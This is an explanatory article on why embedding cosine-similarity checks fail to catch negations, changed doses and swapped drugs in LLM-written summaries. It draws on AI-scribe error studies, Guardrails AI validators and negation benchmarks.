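# Why embedding similarity checks miss negations, dosages and swapped entities

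## What is an embedding similarity check, and how does it judge a summary?

An embedding similarity check automatically tests whether a machine-written summary stays close to the text it summarises. A model turns both texts into vectors, a formula measures how close the vectors are, and the summary passes if they are close enough. Developers add these checks because large language models (LLMs), which now summarise doctor–patient conversations and radiology reports, among other things, sometimes produce hallucinations, fluent statements that nothing in the source supports.

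The check is meant to test whether a summary is faithful, meaning that its source supports everything it states. Faithfulness differs from factuality, which is whether a statement is true in the real world. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The date may well be right, but the addition is unfaithful because the reference text does not contain it. Medical summaries need this stricter standard because clinicians read them to learn what the record holds. A dose that no doctor ordered is an error even if it is the usual dose.

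The table shows a short discharge note about warfarin and apixaban, two drugs that prevent blood clots, along with a faithful paraphrase and three corrupted summaries of the note.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Source | Patient has no chest pain. Stop warfarin and start apixaban 5 mg twice daily. |
| Faithful paraphrase | The patient is free of chest pain. Switch from warfarin to apixaban, 5 mg two times a day. |
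| Negation dropped | Patient has chest pain. Stop warfarin and start apixaban 5 mg twice daily. |
| Dose changed | Patient has no chest pain. Stop warfarin and start apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily. |
| Drugs exchanged | Patient has no chest pain. Stop apixaban and start warfarin 5 mg twice daily. |

Each corrupted summary forms a minimal pair with the source, meaning that the two texts differ by one small change that alters the meaning. Dropping "no" adds a false symptom that could send someone to an emergency department. The new dose is half what the doctor ordered. Swapping the drugs puts the patient back on the medicine the doctor wanted to stop, at a dose meant for the other one.

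### From two texts to one number

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers, called a vector, that a model assigns to a piece of text. Developers train these models to give similar vectors to texts on similar subjects. Pieces of text with similar meaning "often end up closer to each other" than unrelated ones, according to Aalto University's course page *Embeddings and Similarity*. The small free model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a common choice for these checks, produces 384 numbers whether the input is a single sentence or a long paragraph.

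The standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors *u* and *v*:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors position by position and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies their lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24 and the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25, so the similarity is 0.96. A similarity of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. Some tools report cosine distance instead, which is 1 minus the similarity, so small values mean close texts. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (2025) describes a similarity of 1 as complete overlap between the embeddings, but this doesn't mean the texts are the same. If the model discards a difference between two texts when it builds their vectors, no formula applied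 to those vectors can recover it.

A similarity check therefore assumes, as Alansari and Luqman state, that a faithful output should lie close to its sources in the embedding space. It can catch errors only if unfaithful outputs lie further away.

### The steps of a check

Most similarity checks follow the same procedure:

1. Split the source into chunks, such as single sentences or short paragraphs.
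2. Embed each chunk and store the vectors.
3. Split the summary into sentences and embed each one with the same model.
4. For each summary sentence, find the source chunk with the highest cosine similarity.
5. Compare that similarity with a threshold, the score at which the check switches between pass and flag.

Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, writes the fourth step as a formula. With *r* for the text under test, *D* for the set of source chunks and φ for the embedding model, the score is

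*S*(*r*) = 1 − max cos(φ(*r*), φ(*d*)), taken over all chunks *d* in *D*

and a high score marks a likely hallucination. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, used the sentence-by-sentence version with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 as a baseline on summaries of medical dialogues and chest X-ray reports. Because of the maximum, a single well-matched chunk is enough for a sentence to pass, however badly the sentence fits the rest of the source. The procedure also says nothing about omissions. A summary of the discharge note that left out the drug change altogether would pass, since its one remaining sentence has a close match.

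A crude embedding makes the arithmetic simple enough to do by hand. Each word in the language has its own position in the vector, which holds the number of times that word occurs in the sentence. For sentences that repeat no word, the cosine is then the number of shared words divided by the square root of the product of the two sentence lengths. "Patient has chest pain" shares four words with the five-word original, so it scores 4/√(4 × 5), or 0.89. The sentence with the wrong dose shares eight of nine words with its original and also scores 0.89. The sentence with the drugs exchanged uses the same nine words in a different order, so it scores 1. The two sentences of the faithful paraphrase score only 0.51 and 0.40.

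With a threshold of 0.8, this toy check passes all three corrupted summaries, which are missed errors, and flags the correct paraphrase, which is a false alarm. Moving the threshold cannot fix this, because any value low enough to pass the paraphrase also passes the corrupted versions. Trained embedding models handle the paraphrase far better than word counts do, since they learn that "twice daily" and "two times a day" belong together. But the paraphrase still has to score above every corrupted version, and the corrupted versions have an advantage because they copy nearly all their words from the source.

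### What Guardrails AI's validators promise

Guardrails AI, which publishes an open-source library for testing LLM output, offers several ready-made similarity checks, which it calls validators. The one closest to the procedure above is provenance_embeddings. According to Guardrails AI's *Provenance Embeddings* (2024), this validator checks whether the sources can support a generated text by splitting and embedding both, then measuring the distance from each piece of the generated text to the nearest source chunks.

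The validator counts a sentence as supported when its cosine distance from the source falls below a threshold, which is 0.8 by default. A distance of 0.8 is a similarity of 0.2, or an angle of about 78 degrees, which is not far from the right angle between vectors with nothing in common. The documentation's parameter list describes the threshold as the "minimum cosine distance", which would imply the opposite rule, but the rest of the documentation supports the rule above. The usage example sets the threshold to 0.2, with a comment that lower values make the validator stricter. Guardrails AI explains in its tutorial *Adding Provenance guardrails to the workflow* that 0 means a response is very close to the source and 1 means it is not close. The tutorial uses a threshold of 0.3, described as "more sensitive than usual".

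So the check requires a similarity above 0.8 if a developer copies the example, but only a little over 0.2 if they leave the setting alone. Anyone who mistakes the default for a similarity of 0.8 will think the check is strict when it lets almost anything on a related subject through. The default response to a failure is "noop", meaning do nothing, so the developer has to choose separately whether to delete the sentence, raise an error or ask the LLM to try again.

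The tutorial's demonstration contains both a false alarm and a missed error, although the company presents it as the check working. The validator compares five sentences of LLM advice with a long article on training cats to use a litter box. At a threshold of 0.3, it deletes one sentence, which advises owners to put the box in a good spot away from busy and noisy areas, even though the article recommends "a quiet, low-traffic spot". It keeps a sentence that advises owners not to punish the cat or confine her to just one room, even though the article never mentions punishment and recommends a small room for strays. The company explains that the deleted sentence "wasn't deemed relevant", and relevance is a fair description of what an embedding measures.

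A second validator, extracted_summary_sentences_match, is built for summaries. Guardrails AI's *Extracted Summary Sentences Match* (2024) describes it as a check that a summary's sentences match the original text, and a comment in the sample code indicates that an "Inaccurate summary" fails. Its threshold is a similarity, 0.8 in the example and 0.7 by default. The company warns that a correct summary will fail if it is abstractive, meaning that it rephrases the source instead of copying sentences from it. (It calls these failures false negatives; in the terms used here they are false alarms.) This is a large exception because LLMs usually write abstractive summaries. Alansari and Luqman note that these are more prone to hallucination than extractive ones, since rephrasing can introduce errors.

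Guardrails AI claims less for similar_to_document, which compares the whole generated text with one whole document at a default similarity threshold of 0.7. *Similar To Document* (2024) recommends it where a "golden" answer already exists and new answers should resemble it. But the company lists the validator under factuality and summarisation, where a developer looking for a faithfulness check would find it. In the example that passes, a paragraph on large language models lists machine translation and question answering among their uses, though the reference document mentions neither. The pass is correct for a test of resemblance but would be a missed error in a test of faithfulness.

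| Validator | What it compares | Lowest similarity that passes |
|---|---|---|
| provenance_embeddings | each output sentence with the nearest source chunks | about 0.2 by default; 0.8 and 0.7 in the examples |
| extracted_summary_sentences_match | each summary sentence with the source documents | 0.7 by default; 0.8 in the example |
| similar_to_document | the whole output with one whole document | 0.7 by default and in the example |

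The texts that fail in these examples are about Pluto, candy for cats and graph neural networks, and each strays from its source's subject. None of them keeps the subject and changes a single detail, as the error in the discharge note does.

### Why developers use them

The most obvious reason to use a similarity check is speed. The usual alternative is an entailment check, which uses a classifier trained on natural language inference (NLI) to decide whether one text supports, contradicts or leaves open another. Faujdar and Kadvani (2026), in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, timed both on an ordinary laptop without a graphics processor. Their similarity check (22 million parameters) scored about 58 texts a second, and their entailment check (184 million parameters) scored 3.9. At those rates, a test set of 2,000 texts takes about half a minute with the similarity check and nine minutes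 with the entailment check. On summaries, though, neither method did much better than chance.

The difference in computation grows with document length. Checking a ten-sentence summary against a source of forty chunks takes fifty runs of an embedding model, one for each piece of text, and then simple arithmetic to compare them. An entailment classifier has to read each sentence together with each chunk, which takes four hundred runs. Many applications also have embeddings of the source already. In retrieval-augmented generation, where software looks up relevant passages and gives them to the LLM, the passages usually have stored embeddings. Mohiuddin (2023), in *Reducing Hallucinations with Provenance Guardrails*, presents reusing them as a selling point of Guardrails AI's validators. The company also publishes an entailment version, described in *Provenance NLI* (2024), which uses embeddings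 only to find the relevant chunks and another model to make the judgment.

Comparing whole documents takes even less compute, but it can leave out much of a long document. All-MiniLM-L6-v2, the default model of similar_to_document, cuts its input off at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The documents in Faujdar and Kadvani's summarisation test had a median length of 3,458 characters. At roughly five characters to a token, the vector would represent only about the first third of a document that long.

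The other attraction of a similarity check is that its embedding model comes ready to use, whereas a supervised detector has to learn from thousands of texts that people have marked as faithful or unfaithful. Labels are still the sensible way to set the threshold, though. Faujdar and Kadvani set aside 1,000 labelled examples for each task and chose the threshold that maximised the share of errors caught minus the share of faithful texts flagged. *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (2026) tuned its threshold on hand-labelled pairs and arrived at 0.89 for a Gemini embedding model. It also reports an extracted hypothesis that had drifted from the original's meaning but still scored 0.875, just below that threshold and well above the 0.7 and 0.8 in Guardrails AI's examples. *JointCQ* (2025), which uses a different model to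 match claims to the sentences they came from, sets its threshold at 0.5.

A threshold that works for one kind of text can't safely be reused on another. Sinha calibrated a detector that averages the nearest-chunk distance with two other scores, setting the threshold each time to catch about 95% of the errors. The threshold was 0.474 for questions paired with answers to other questions, and 0.060 for subtler errors that ChatGPT had written.

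## How often do real high-stakes summaries contain these errors?

The corrupted discharge notes above are invented, but AI scribes make errors of all three kinds. These programs draft clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and the doctor then reviews and signs each note. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, found at least one verified error in 31.3% of the notes they collected from three commercial scribes. Wrong doses, reversed negations and mixed-up people made up about one in seven of those errors. Published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries.

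### An audit of three commercial scribes

Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three products and got back 565 notes. They used 57 recordings of UK doctors with actors as patients, 45 simulated US outpatient visits and 40 scenarios they wrote themselves. No real patient took part, and none of the products had a patient record to draw on.

Claude Opus 5 searched every note and its transcript twelve times, eleven times for one specific kind of error and once for anything else. It found 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each received the note, the transcript and an instruction to reject the candidate if they defensibly could. GPT-5.4 settled disagreements. Only 618 candidates survived, about one in ten of those reviewed. Several searches could find the same error, and a language model grouped the 618 findings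 into roughly 265 distinct errors. Grouping them by embedding similarity gave 352 to 529, depending on the threshold, because embeddings often failed to match two descriptions of the same error.

Two clinicians checked samples of the candidate errors without knowing which ones the models had kept. A physician among the authors upheld 20 of 21 verified errors, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. But they also accepted all 13 candidates in their samples that the models had rejected. Either the models were stricter than doctors would be, or doctors tend to agree with whatever is flagged. The authors work for Composo, which sells evaluation tools, though they used none of its products in the audit.

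| Type of error | Candidates reviewed | Verified | Share verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measured value | 115 | 37 | 32.2% |
| Wrong person or source | 135 | 28 | 20.7% |
| Negation reversed | 167 | 24 | 14.4% |
| All types | 5,898 | 618 | 10.5% |

Errors in doses, negations and people make up 7% of the candidate errors but 14% of the verified ones. A reviewer can settle these by checking the transcript, for example to see whether a dose matches. Whether a note should have mentioned something is a matter of judgement, and only 6.1% of the suspected omissions were confirmed. A strict review therefore makes these three kinds of error look like a larger share of the problem than a lenient one would.

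The 14% also leaves out some errors. Fox and colleagues didn't search specifically for wrong drug names, which need a terminology database to grade properly, but they found some anyway. One note replaced the ibuprofen a patient took for menstrual cramps with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Another turned Cetraben, a skin cream, into cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. Both belong to the largest group of findings, 111 errors in allergies and medication lists. The same group includes a paracetamol dose recorded as half of what the doctor said, and a definite aspirin allergy recorded for a patient with chest pain whose answer to the allergy question was inaudible. That error could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

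However, a few bad notes can inflate the count. One note that mixed up the patient's relatives in a family history accounts for 18 findings. The second-largest group, 93 findings, consists of invented names and sexes, which a scribe with access to the patient's record would have less reason to make up. Excluding invented names, sexes and calendar dates lowers the share of notes with an error from 31.3% to 24.8%.

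### What doctors report from real visits

Evidence from real patients looks more reassuring. In a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report that 68% of the rated notes raised no concerns and 94.7% had no significant errors, meaning errors that scored 4 or 5 on a 0-to-5 scale of the harm they could do if nobody corrected them. Omissions affected 18% of notes, hallucinations 11.5%, and details from the conversation that the scribe wrongly included or credited to the wrong person 9.3%.

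The physicians didn't count dose, negation and person errors separately, but their examples include similar errors. One note listed the spouse's anxiety drug as the patient's (severity 2). Another wrongly stated that a patient was on methadone (3). Others gave the wrong dose in the treatment plan or falsely stated that a patient had diabetes (both 4).

Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, looked at complaints instead. Doctors in a large US hospital system could type comments about a note into the scribe's app, and did so for 467 of 50,123 visits. The researchers grouped the comments by topic using sentence embeddings, which works because grouping only requires measuring how related the comments are. After they removed comments unrelated to safety, 390 remained. Of these, 72 (18.5%) concerned drug names, doses or instructions, and 37 (9.5%) concerned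 statements credited to the wrong person, confusion over who was in the room, or wrong past diagnoses.

We can't determine from these figures how often such errors occur. Of the 470 doctors, 415 never left a comment, and one left 151. Doctors can also correct a mistake without reporting it. Dai and colleagues call their results signals that safety problems exist, and the data don't support a stronger claim.

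### Ontario's procurement tests

Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, gave every company bidding to sell AI scribes to Ontario's health providers the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals reviewed the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports the results for the 20 companies that won approval. Notes from 12 of the 20 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine companies' notes contained invented information, and 17 companies' notes missed key details of the patients' mental health in at least one of the two tests.

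The 60% figure is a share of companies, not of notes. Since the companies all worked from the same recordings, a single drug name that was hard to make out could explain many of the 12 failures. The companies' marks are clearer evidence of how little accuracy counted. It was worth 4% of the total score, with no minimum, so a company could score zero on it and still win approval.

Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) quotes the consultant Will Falk, who objects that the tests covered scribes from 2024 and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. The first objection is fair as far as error rates go, but Fox and colleagues still found wrong drugs and doses in notes collected in June and August 2026. The second depends on whether doctors review the notes. Ontario's guidelines tell them to, but the Auditor General of Ontario found that nobody required them to confirm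 that they had. In the Davis pilot, doctors left 14.9% of the 960 drafts with editing data unchanged, though some of those drafts were presumably correct.

Other staged tests found fewer errors of this kind. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) tested two commercial scribes by having researchers and medical residents read them scripts from 11 real visits. The residents found errors in 31 of the 44 notes, but only 10 of the 127 errors were wrong statements, and most of the rest were omissions. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues, 2025) compared six scribes for primary care and found omissions from all six, but no errors in names or numbers.

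### Errors of hearing and errors of summarising

A scribe that works from audio can fail when the speech recogniser gets a word wrong or when the language model writes a wrong note from a correct transcript. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* gives examples of both from a clinic that keeps its notes in Dutch. The recogniser turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", meaning plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient reported no fun. Any reader would spot those errors. Cetirizine in place of Cetraben is probably a recognition error too, but it looks normal in a medication list. In the clinic's example of a summarising error, a patient talked about past cancer care and the note for the cardiologist included the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy".

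Some errors occur because the audio never contained the information. Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, had pharmacists record 100 simulated interviews about patients' medicines with camera glasses, then gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro either the video or only its sound. The model got the strength and form of a medicine right 28% of the time from sound alone and 97% of the time with video, mostly because it omitted more without video (358 omissions, against 10). It also made 52 wrong entries from sound alone and 36 with video, a difference that could be chance. Even with video, the model recorded a 145 mg product as 160 mg and replaced one drug in a combination pill with another.

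These errors also occur in summaries of written notes, where speech recognition can't cause them. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 summarize the doctors' notes from 100 emergency department visits, and emergency physicians reviewed the results. GPT-4 contradicted the notes in 10% of summaries and GPT-3.5 in 36%. GPT-4 also added unsupported information in 42% and left out something relevant in 47%. Its ten contradictions include a test reported as positive when it was negative, a pelvic scan reported as normal when it wasn't, and a former drinker who had never smoked described as a former smoker. Both models date from 2023, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

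The audit by Fox and colleagues hints at the same thing. Scribe A, which received transcripts, made errors in 21.3% of its notes. Scribes B and C, which listened to recordings, made errors in 40.4% and 42.3%. These are different products, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of mishearing, but mishearing can't explain Scribe A's errors.

If the transcript already contains the wrong drug and the note repeats it, an automatic check that compares the note only with the transcript won't catch the error. Catching it requires the recording, the patient's existing medication list or a doctor who remembers the conversation.

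### Why the rates differ so much

Some of the spread in these rates depends on whether errors are counted per sentence or per note. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) had 50 doctors check 12,999 sentences in 450 notes on staged consultations. They found hallucinations in 191 sentences, or 1.47%, the lowest figure in the range above, but as many as 42% of the notes could contain one. The 1.47% is also an average across 18 different set-ups. In one of them, which extracted facts from the transcript before writing the note, the model produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, compared with 9 with a simpler prompt.

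The reviewer's standard can matter even more. Fox and colleagues gave the same model 1,295 of their candidate errors, from a sample of 115 notes, with a looser instruction to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. For the same notes, the share of candidates it verified rose from 9.3% to 79.0%, and the share of notes with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

Much of the gap between the Davis pilot's 5.3% of notes with a serious error and the audit's 31.3% arises because the pilot's figure counts only errors with severity scores of 4 and 5. The two nearly agree on the only measure they report in the same way, the share of notes with an omission, which was 18% in the pilot and 15.4% in the audit. The gap is therefore not good evidence that scribes do better with real patients than with actors. The Davis physicians also judged their own notes without comparing them with a transcript,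 so they could easily have missed a changed number.

| Study | Material | Rate of counted errors | Errors close to the three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | 565 notes, staged visits | 31.3% of notes | 89 of 618 findings |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 notes, real visits | 32% of notes; 5.3% serious | examples only |
| Dai and colleagues | comments on 467 real visits | none possible | 109 of 390 safety comments |
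| Auditor General of Ontario | two staged recordings, 20 companies | all 20 companies | wrong drug from 12 companies |
| Biro and colleagues | 44 notes, re-enacted visits | 70% of notes | at most 10 or so of 127 errors |
| Asgari and colleagues | 12,999 sentences, staged visits | 1.47% of sentences hallucinated | 56 negations among 191 hallucinations |
| Williams and colleagues | 100 summaries by GPT-4, real notes | 67% of summaries | at most 10 contradictions |

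The categories in the last column don't match exactly. For example, the medication comments that Dai and colleagues collected include misspelled names and vague instructions, and "wrong output" in the test by Biro and colleagues covers any incorrect statement. Still, wrong negations, doses, drugs and people are a minority of errors in every study that counts errors by type, and omissions usually outnumber them. Negations stand out only among hallucinations, where Asgari and colleagues counted 56, about one for every eight notes.

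### How much harm the errors could do

The severity scores in these studies are estimates of what would happen if nobody corrected the note. None of the researchers followed patients to see whether an error hurt anyone. Asgari and colleagues classed 44% of the hallucinated sentences as major, meaning that they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Fox and colleagues graded 476 of 617 verified errors as critical, though their filters had already removed most of the trivial ones. Williams and colleagues found that errors in GPT-4's summaries averaged only 0.57 on a harm scale from 0 to 7, and that contradictions of the note scored slightly higher than hallucinations or omissions.

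An error can also persist after the visit. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, point out that other clinicians copy signed notes forward, summarise them in referrals and feed them to other AI tools, so a wrong dose in one note may reappear in the next medication list. Later checks then compare the next summary with the signed note, so a summary that repeats the wrong dose will pass.

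## Do embeddings notice when a sentence is negated?

Embeddings reflect negation only weakly. Embedding models usually give a sentence and its negation a high cosine similarity, sometimes higher than the sentence gets with a faithful paraphrase. A similarity check can catch a reversed negation only if the altered sentence scores lower than an ordinary paraphrase.

### A test on sentences that people had rated

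Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested this with the STS Benchmark, a collection of sentence pairs that people rated for similarity from 0 to 5. One pair, "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", has a rating of 0.96 after Cao rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. Cao negated the first sentence, then compared the original's embedding with those of its paraphrase and its negation. With the model gte-base, the paraphrase scored 0.82 and the negation 0.94. The negation scored higher on eight of the nine models in this example, and the two tied at 0.95 on the ninth.

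Cao then repeated the comparison across the benchmark. A rule-based tool negated the first sentence of each pair by adding or removing a word such as "not", turning "The horse is white" into "The horse is not white". Eight recent open embedding models scored each original sentence against its negation and against its partner, the other sentence in the pair. Cao sorted the pairs into five groups by human rating and counted how often the negation was closer to the original and how often the partner was. The table gives all the results as the share of cases in which the negation was closer, averaged over the models.

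| Human rating of the partner | What the partner is like | Negation closer than partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | different topic, or same topic and little else | 99.27% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | roughly the same meaning, with some details different | 51.57% |
| 0.8 to 1 | a paraphrase or nearly one | 22.75% |

Cao reports the last result in reverse, saying that the paraphrase was closer in 77.25% of cases. Cao gives no percentages for the two groups rated between 0.2 and 0.6, but describes their results as similar to those in the top row.

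The 99.27% figure is the least informative, even though it looks the worst. The sentences in that group have little to do with the originals they are paired with, while a negation keeps the original's subject and nearly all its words, so the negation should be closer. The bottom row matters most for checking summaries, because a good summary sentence is a paraphrase of its source. In almost a quarter of the cases in that row, the models placed the negation closer to the original than they placed the paraphrase.

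The 77.25% figure may come from a different part of the benchmark than the one Cao describes. Cao says the comparison used the training portion, but the eight models' average accuracy in a later test on the remaining portions is also 77.25%. In that test, individual models picked the paraphrase over the negation between 72.55% and 83.64% of the time.

Cao's comparison is also easier than a similarity check's task, because it only requires the paraphrase to score higher than the negation. A check scores a single summary sentence, with no alternative to compare it with, and applies one threshold to everything. Every negated sentence in Cao's experiment scored between 0.6 and 1 against its original with every model, so the default setting of Guardrails AI's provenance_embeddings validator, which passes similarities above about 0.2, would pass all of them. A threshold of 0.6 wouldn't help much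 either. With the E5 family of models, even the pairs that people rated least similar scored between 0.6 and 1.

None of this shows up in the models' ordinary benchmark results, where their similarity scores correlate with human ratings at 0.87 on average (1 would be perfect agreement). A developer who picks a model by such a benchmark therefore learns little about how it handles "not". Cao proposes giving more weight to the positions in the vector that respond to negation, which improves the results but doesn't remove the problem.

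### Medical phrases

The polar bear example has a counterpart in clinical text. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models extract facts from pathology and radiology reports. They needed a way to score free-text answers against the correct ones, so they compared three embedding models on sixteen pairs of short phrases. Five of the pairs are below.

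| Pair | Meaning | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | all-mpnet-base-v2 | embeddinggemma-300m-medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence of tumour / Evidence of tumour | opposite | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| History of diabetes / No history of diabetes | opposite | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| Heart attack / Myocardial infarction | same | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Liver metastases / Metastatic lesion in liver | same | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
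| Renal cell carcinoma / RCC | same | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.74 |

Guardrails AI's similar_to_document uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and a threshold of 0.7 by default. With those settings, a check would pass both pairs of opposites but flag "myocardial infarction" as too dissimilar to "heart attack".

The medical model does much better on synonyms and abbreviations, which is why Spaanderman and colleagues chose it, but it also gives the opposites their highest scores. Rejecting the opposites would take a threshold above 0.97, and no pair with the same meaning on the list scores higher than that. Only the English "Resection" with the Dutch "Resectie" reaches 0.97. Training on medical text therefore doesn't make an embedding safe for checking medical summaries.

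Sixteen hand-picked pairs can't provide an error rate, and all-mpnet-base-v2 did separate the two diabetes phrases, with a score of 0.56. But the researchers warn about the problem even though they use the metric themselves. They recommend handling negation, uncertainty and conditions such as "if metastasis is suspected" with fixed categories and rules.

Blagec, Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in an older biomedical experiment, with models that developers no longer use much. For *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021, first published in a journal in 2019), they trained several kinds of embedding on 1.7 million biomedical articles. They tested them on BIOSSES, 100 sentence pairs that experts had rated for similarity, and the best single model's scores correlated with the ratings at 0.819. They then wrote contradictions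 of some BIOSSES sentences by hand and compared the average scores of 13 negated pairs, 7 pairs with an antonym swapped in, and 11 pairs that the experts had rated highly similar.

All six models scored the contradictions above the truly similar pairs. With sent2vec, the similar pairs averaged 0.71, the negated pairs 0.97 and the antonym pairs 0.98. The gap was far smaller with fastText skip-gram, which scored nearly everything close to 1 (0.971, 0.979 and 0.989). Blagec and colleagues ran no significance test because the sets were so small, and they urge caution. The result is mainly useful as early evidence that a model can correlate well with expert ratings and still fail on contradictions.

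### One word in a long sentence

Length makes the problem worse, because a single "not" is a smaller part of a longer text. Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, using SONAR, a multilingual sentence embedding model. Their 44-word sentence says that additional funding "may be available" for a grant programme. Changing this to "may not be available" gives a similarity of 0.98 with the original, higher than the 0.96 for the harmless rewording "may very well be available".

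The word-count embedding from the discharge-note example puts the two in the same order as SONAR does, with 0.99 for the negation and 0.98 for the rewording. This is because the negation adds one word to the 44-word sentence, while the rewording adds two. SONAR is far more sophisticated, but on this sentence it does no better than counting words.

The example is a single sentence, and it isn't a perfect contradiction. Funding that may be available also may not be, so both versions can be true at once. The same doubt applies to the polar bear headline, which also contains "may", but not to "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour".

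A much larger test by Kersting and colleagues offers indirect evidence of this weakness. They had a language model rewrite passages from the US Code of Federal Regulations, sometimes keeping the meaning and sometimes changing it, and let each checking method leave half of the passages undecided. A plain cosine check wrongly passed 1,185 of the 4,751 altered passages it decided, or 25%. Their own method, which looks at how one sentence leads to the next in the regulations, passed 1.4% of the altered passages it decided. They describe the cosine check's misses as consistent with its known trouble with negation, but they don't report how many of the alterations were negations, and one of their examples instead inserts "mysterious, almost mythical circumstances" into a rule about fees.

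### Types of negation and types of model

The experiments so far mostly involve "not" and "no", but clinical notes express negation in many other ways. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) sorts negation into the types below. The clinical examples are invented.

| Type | How the text signals it | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|
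| Sentential | "no", "not", "none" | No chest pain. |
| Exclusion | "except", "besides", or words such as "all" and "some" | Tolerates all antibiotics except penicillin. |
| Affixal | a prefix or suffix, such as "un-", "non-" or "-less" | Abdomen non-tender. |
| Implicit | a word that is negative in itself, such as "deny" or "lack" | Patient denies chest pain. |
| Contrasting | one of a pair of opposites | Test positive, where the source has "negative". |

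The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to build two test sets of about 1,500 items each from Wikipedia pages. Each item has two search queries and two passages that differ in whether they contain the negation. A model succeeds only if it ranks the right passage first for both queries, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

In tests of 20 models, performance depended heavily on how the model read the texts. Except for Sentence-T5, models that embed the query and the passage separately, as a similarity check does, performed poorly on every type of negation. So did BM25, a traditional method that matches words. All but one of the cross-encoders, which read both texts together and output one score, did well. So did the larger language models and the ColBERT models, which keep a separate vector for each token and compare the texts token by token. A plausible reason is that a model that reads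 both texts can compare "denies chest pain" with "chest pain" directly, whereas a model that embeds each text separately has to encode the negation without knowing what the text will be compared with.

The cross-encoder that did badly, nli-deberta-v3-base, is an entailment model. Its score is weak evidence against entailment checks, because entailment models compare statements and the test used search queries, which usually aren't statements.

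The models did significantly worse on exclusions that use words such as "except" and "besides" than on every other type of negation. Petcu and colleagues point out that exclusions work differently from other negations. "X" and "not X" can't both be true, but a passage about all antibiotics remains relevant to a question about all antibiotics except penicillin. On NevIR, an older negation benchmark, the models handled "no" and "not" better than prefixes or words such as "deny". This is a concern for clinical notes, where "denies" is a standard way to record that a patient doesn't have a symptom. Tests that only add or remove "not" may therefore overstate how well embeddings would do on real notes.

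The test sets have noisy labels, though. People who took the same test got only about 66% of items right, so small differences between models mean little. The test also measures ranking in a search task, and a model that ranks two passages correctly can still score both above a similarity check's threshold.

### What the SemAntoNeg benchmark showed

Sentence-T5's exceptional result may come from its training data. Petcu and colleagues list that data as natural language inference data, the kind used to train entailment checks. Embeddings trained on such data had already stood out three years earlier on the SemAntoNeg benchmark, which Vahtola, Creutz and Tiedemann (2022) introduced in *It Is Not Easy To Detect Paraphrases*.

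Each of the benchmark's 3,152 items gives a sentence and three candidates, only one of which is a paraphrase. For "I'm guilty", the candidates are "I'm innocent", "I'm not guilty" and "I'm not innocent". The paraphrase, "I'm not innocent", adds "not" and uses an antonym, and the two changes cancel out. Each wrong answer makes only one of these changes, so a model that mostly tracks shared words will choose a wrong answer nearly every time and can score far below the 33.3% expected from guessing.

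All-MiniLM-L6-v2, the model in Yan and colleagues' baseline check, scored 1.9%, or about 60 right answers. The larger all-mpnet-base-v2 scored 31.9%. Models tuned on paraphrases ranged from almost 0 to 79.9%, whereas the 15 tuned on inference data scored between 66.6% and 93.6%. Sentence embeddings can therefore capture negation, but those from the general-purpose models that developers usually pick for similarity checks mostly don't. Inference tuning can also hurt paraphrase detection. One inference-tuned model scored 87.4% on SemAntoNeg but only 75.9% on an ordinary paraphrase test, where the best models exceed 90%.

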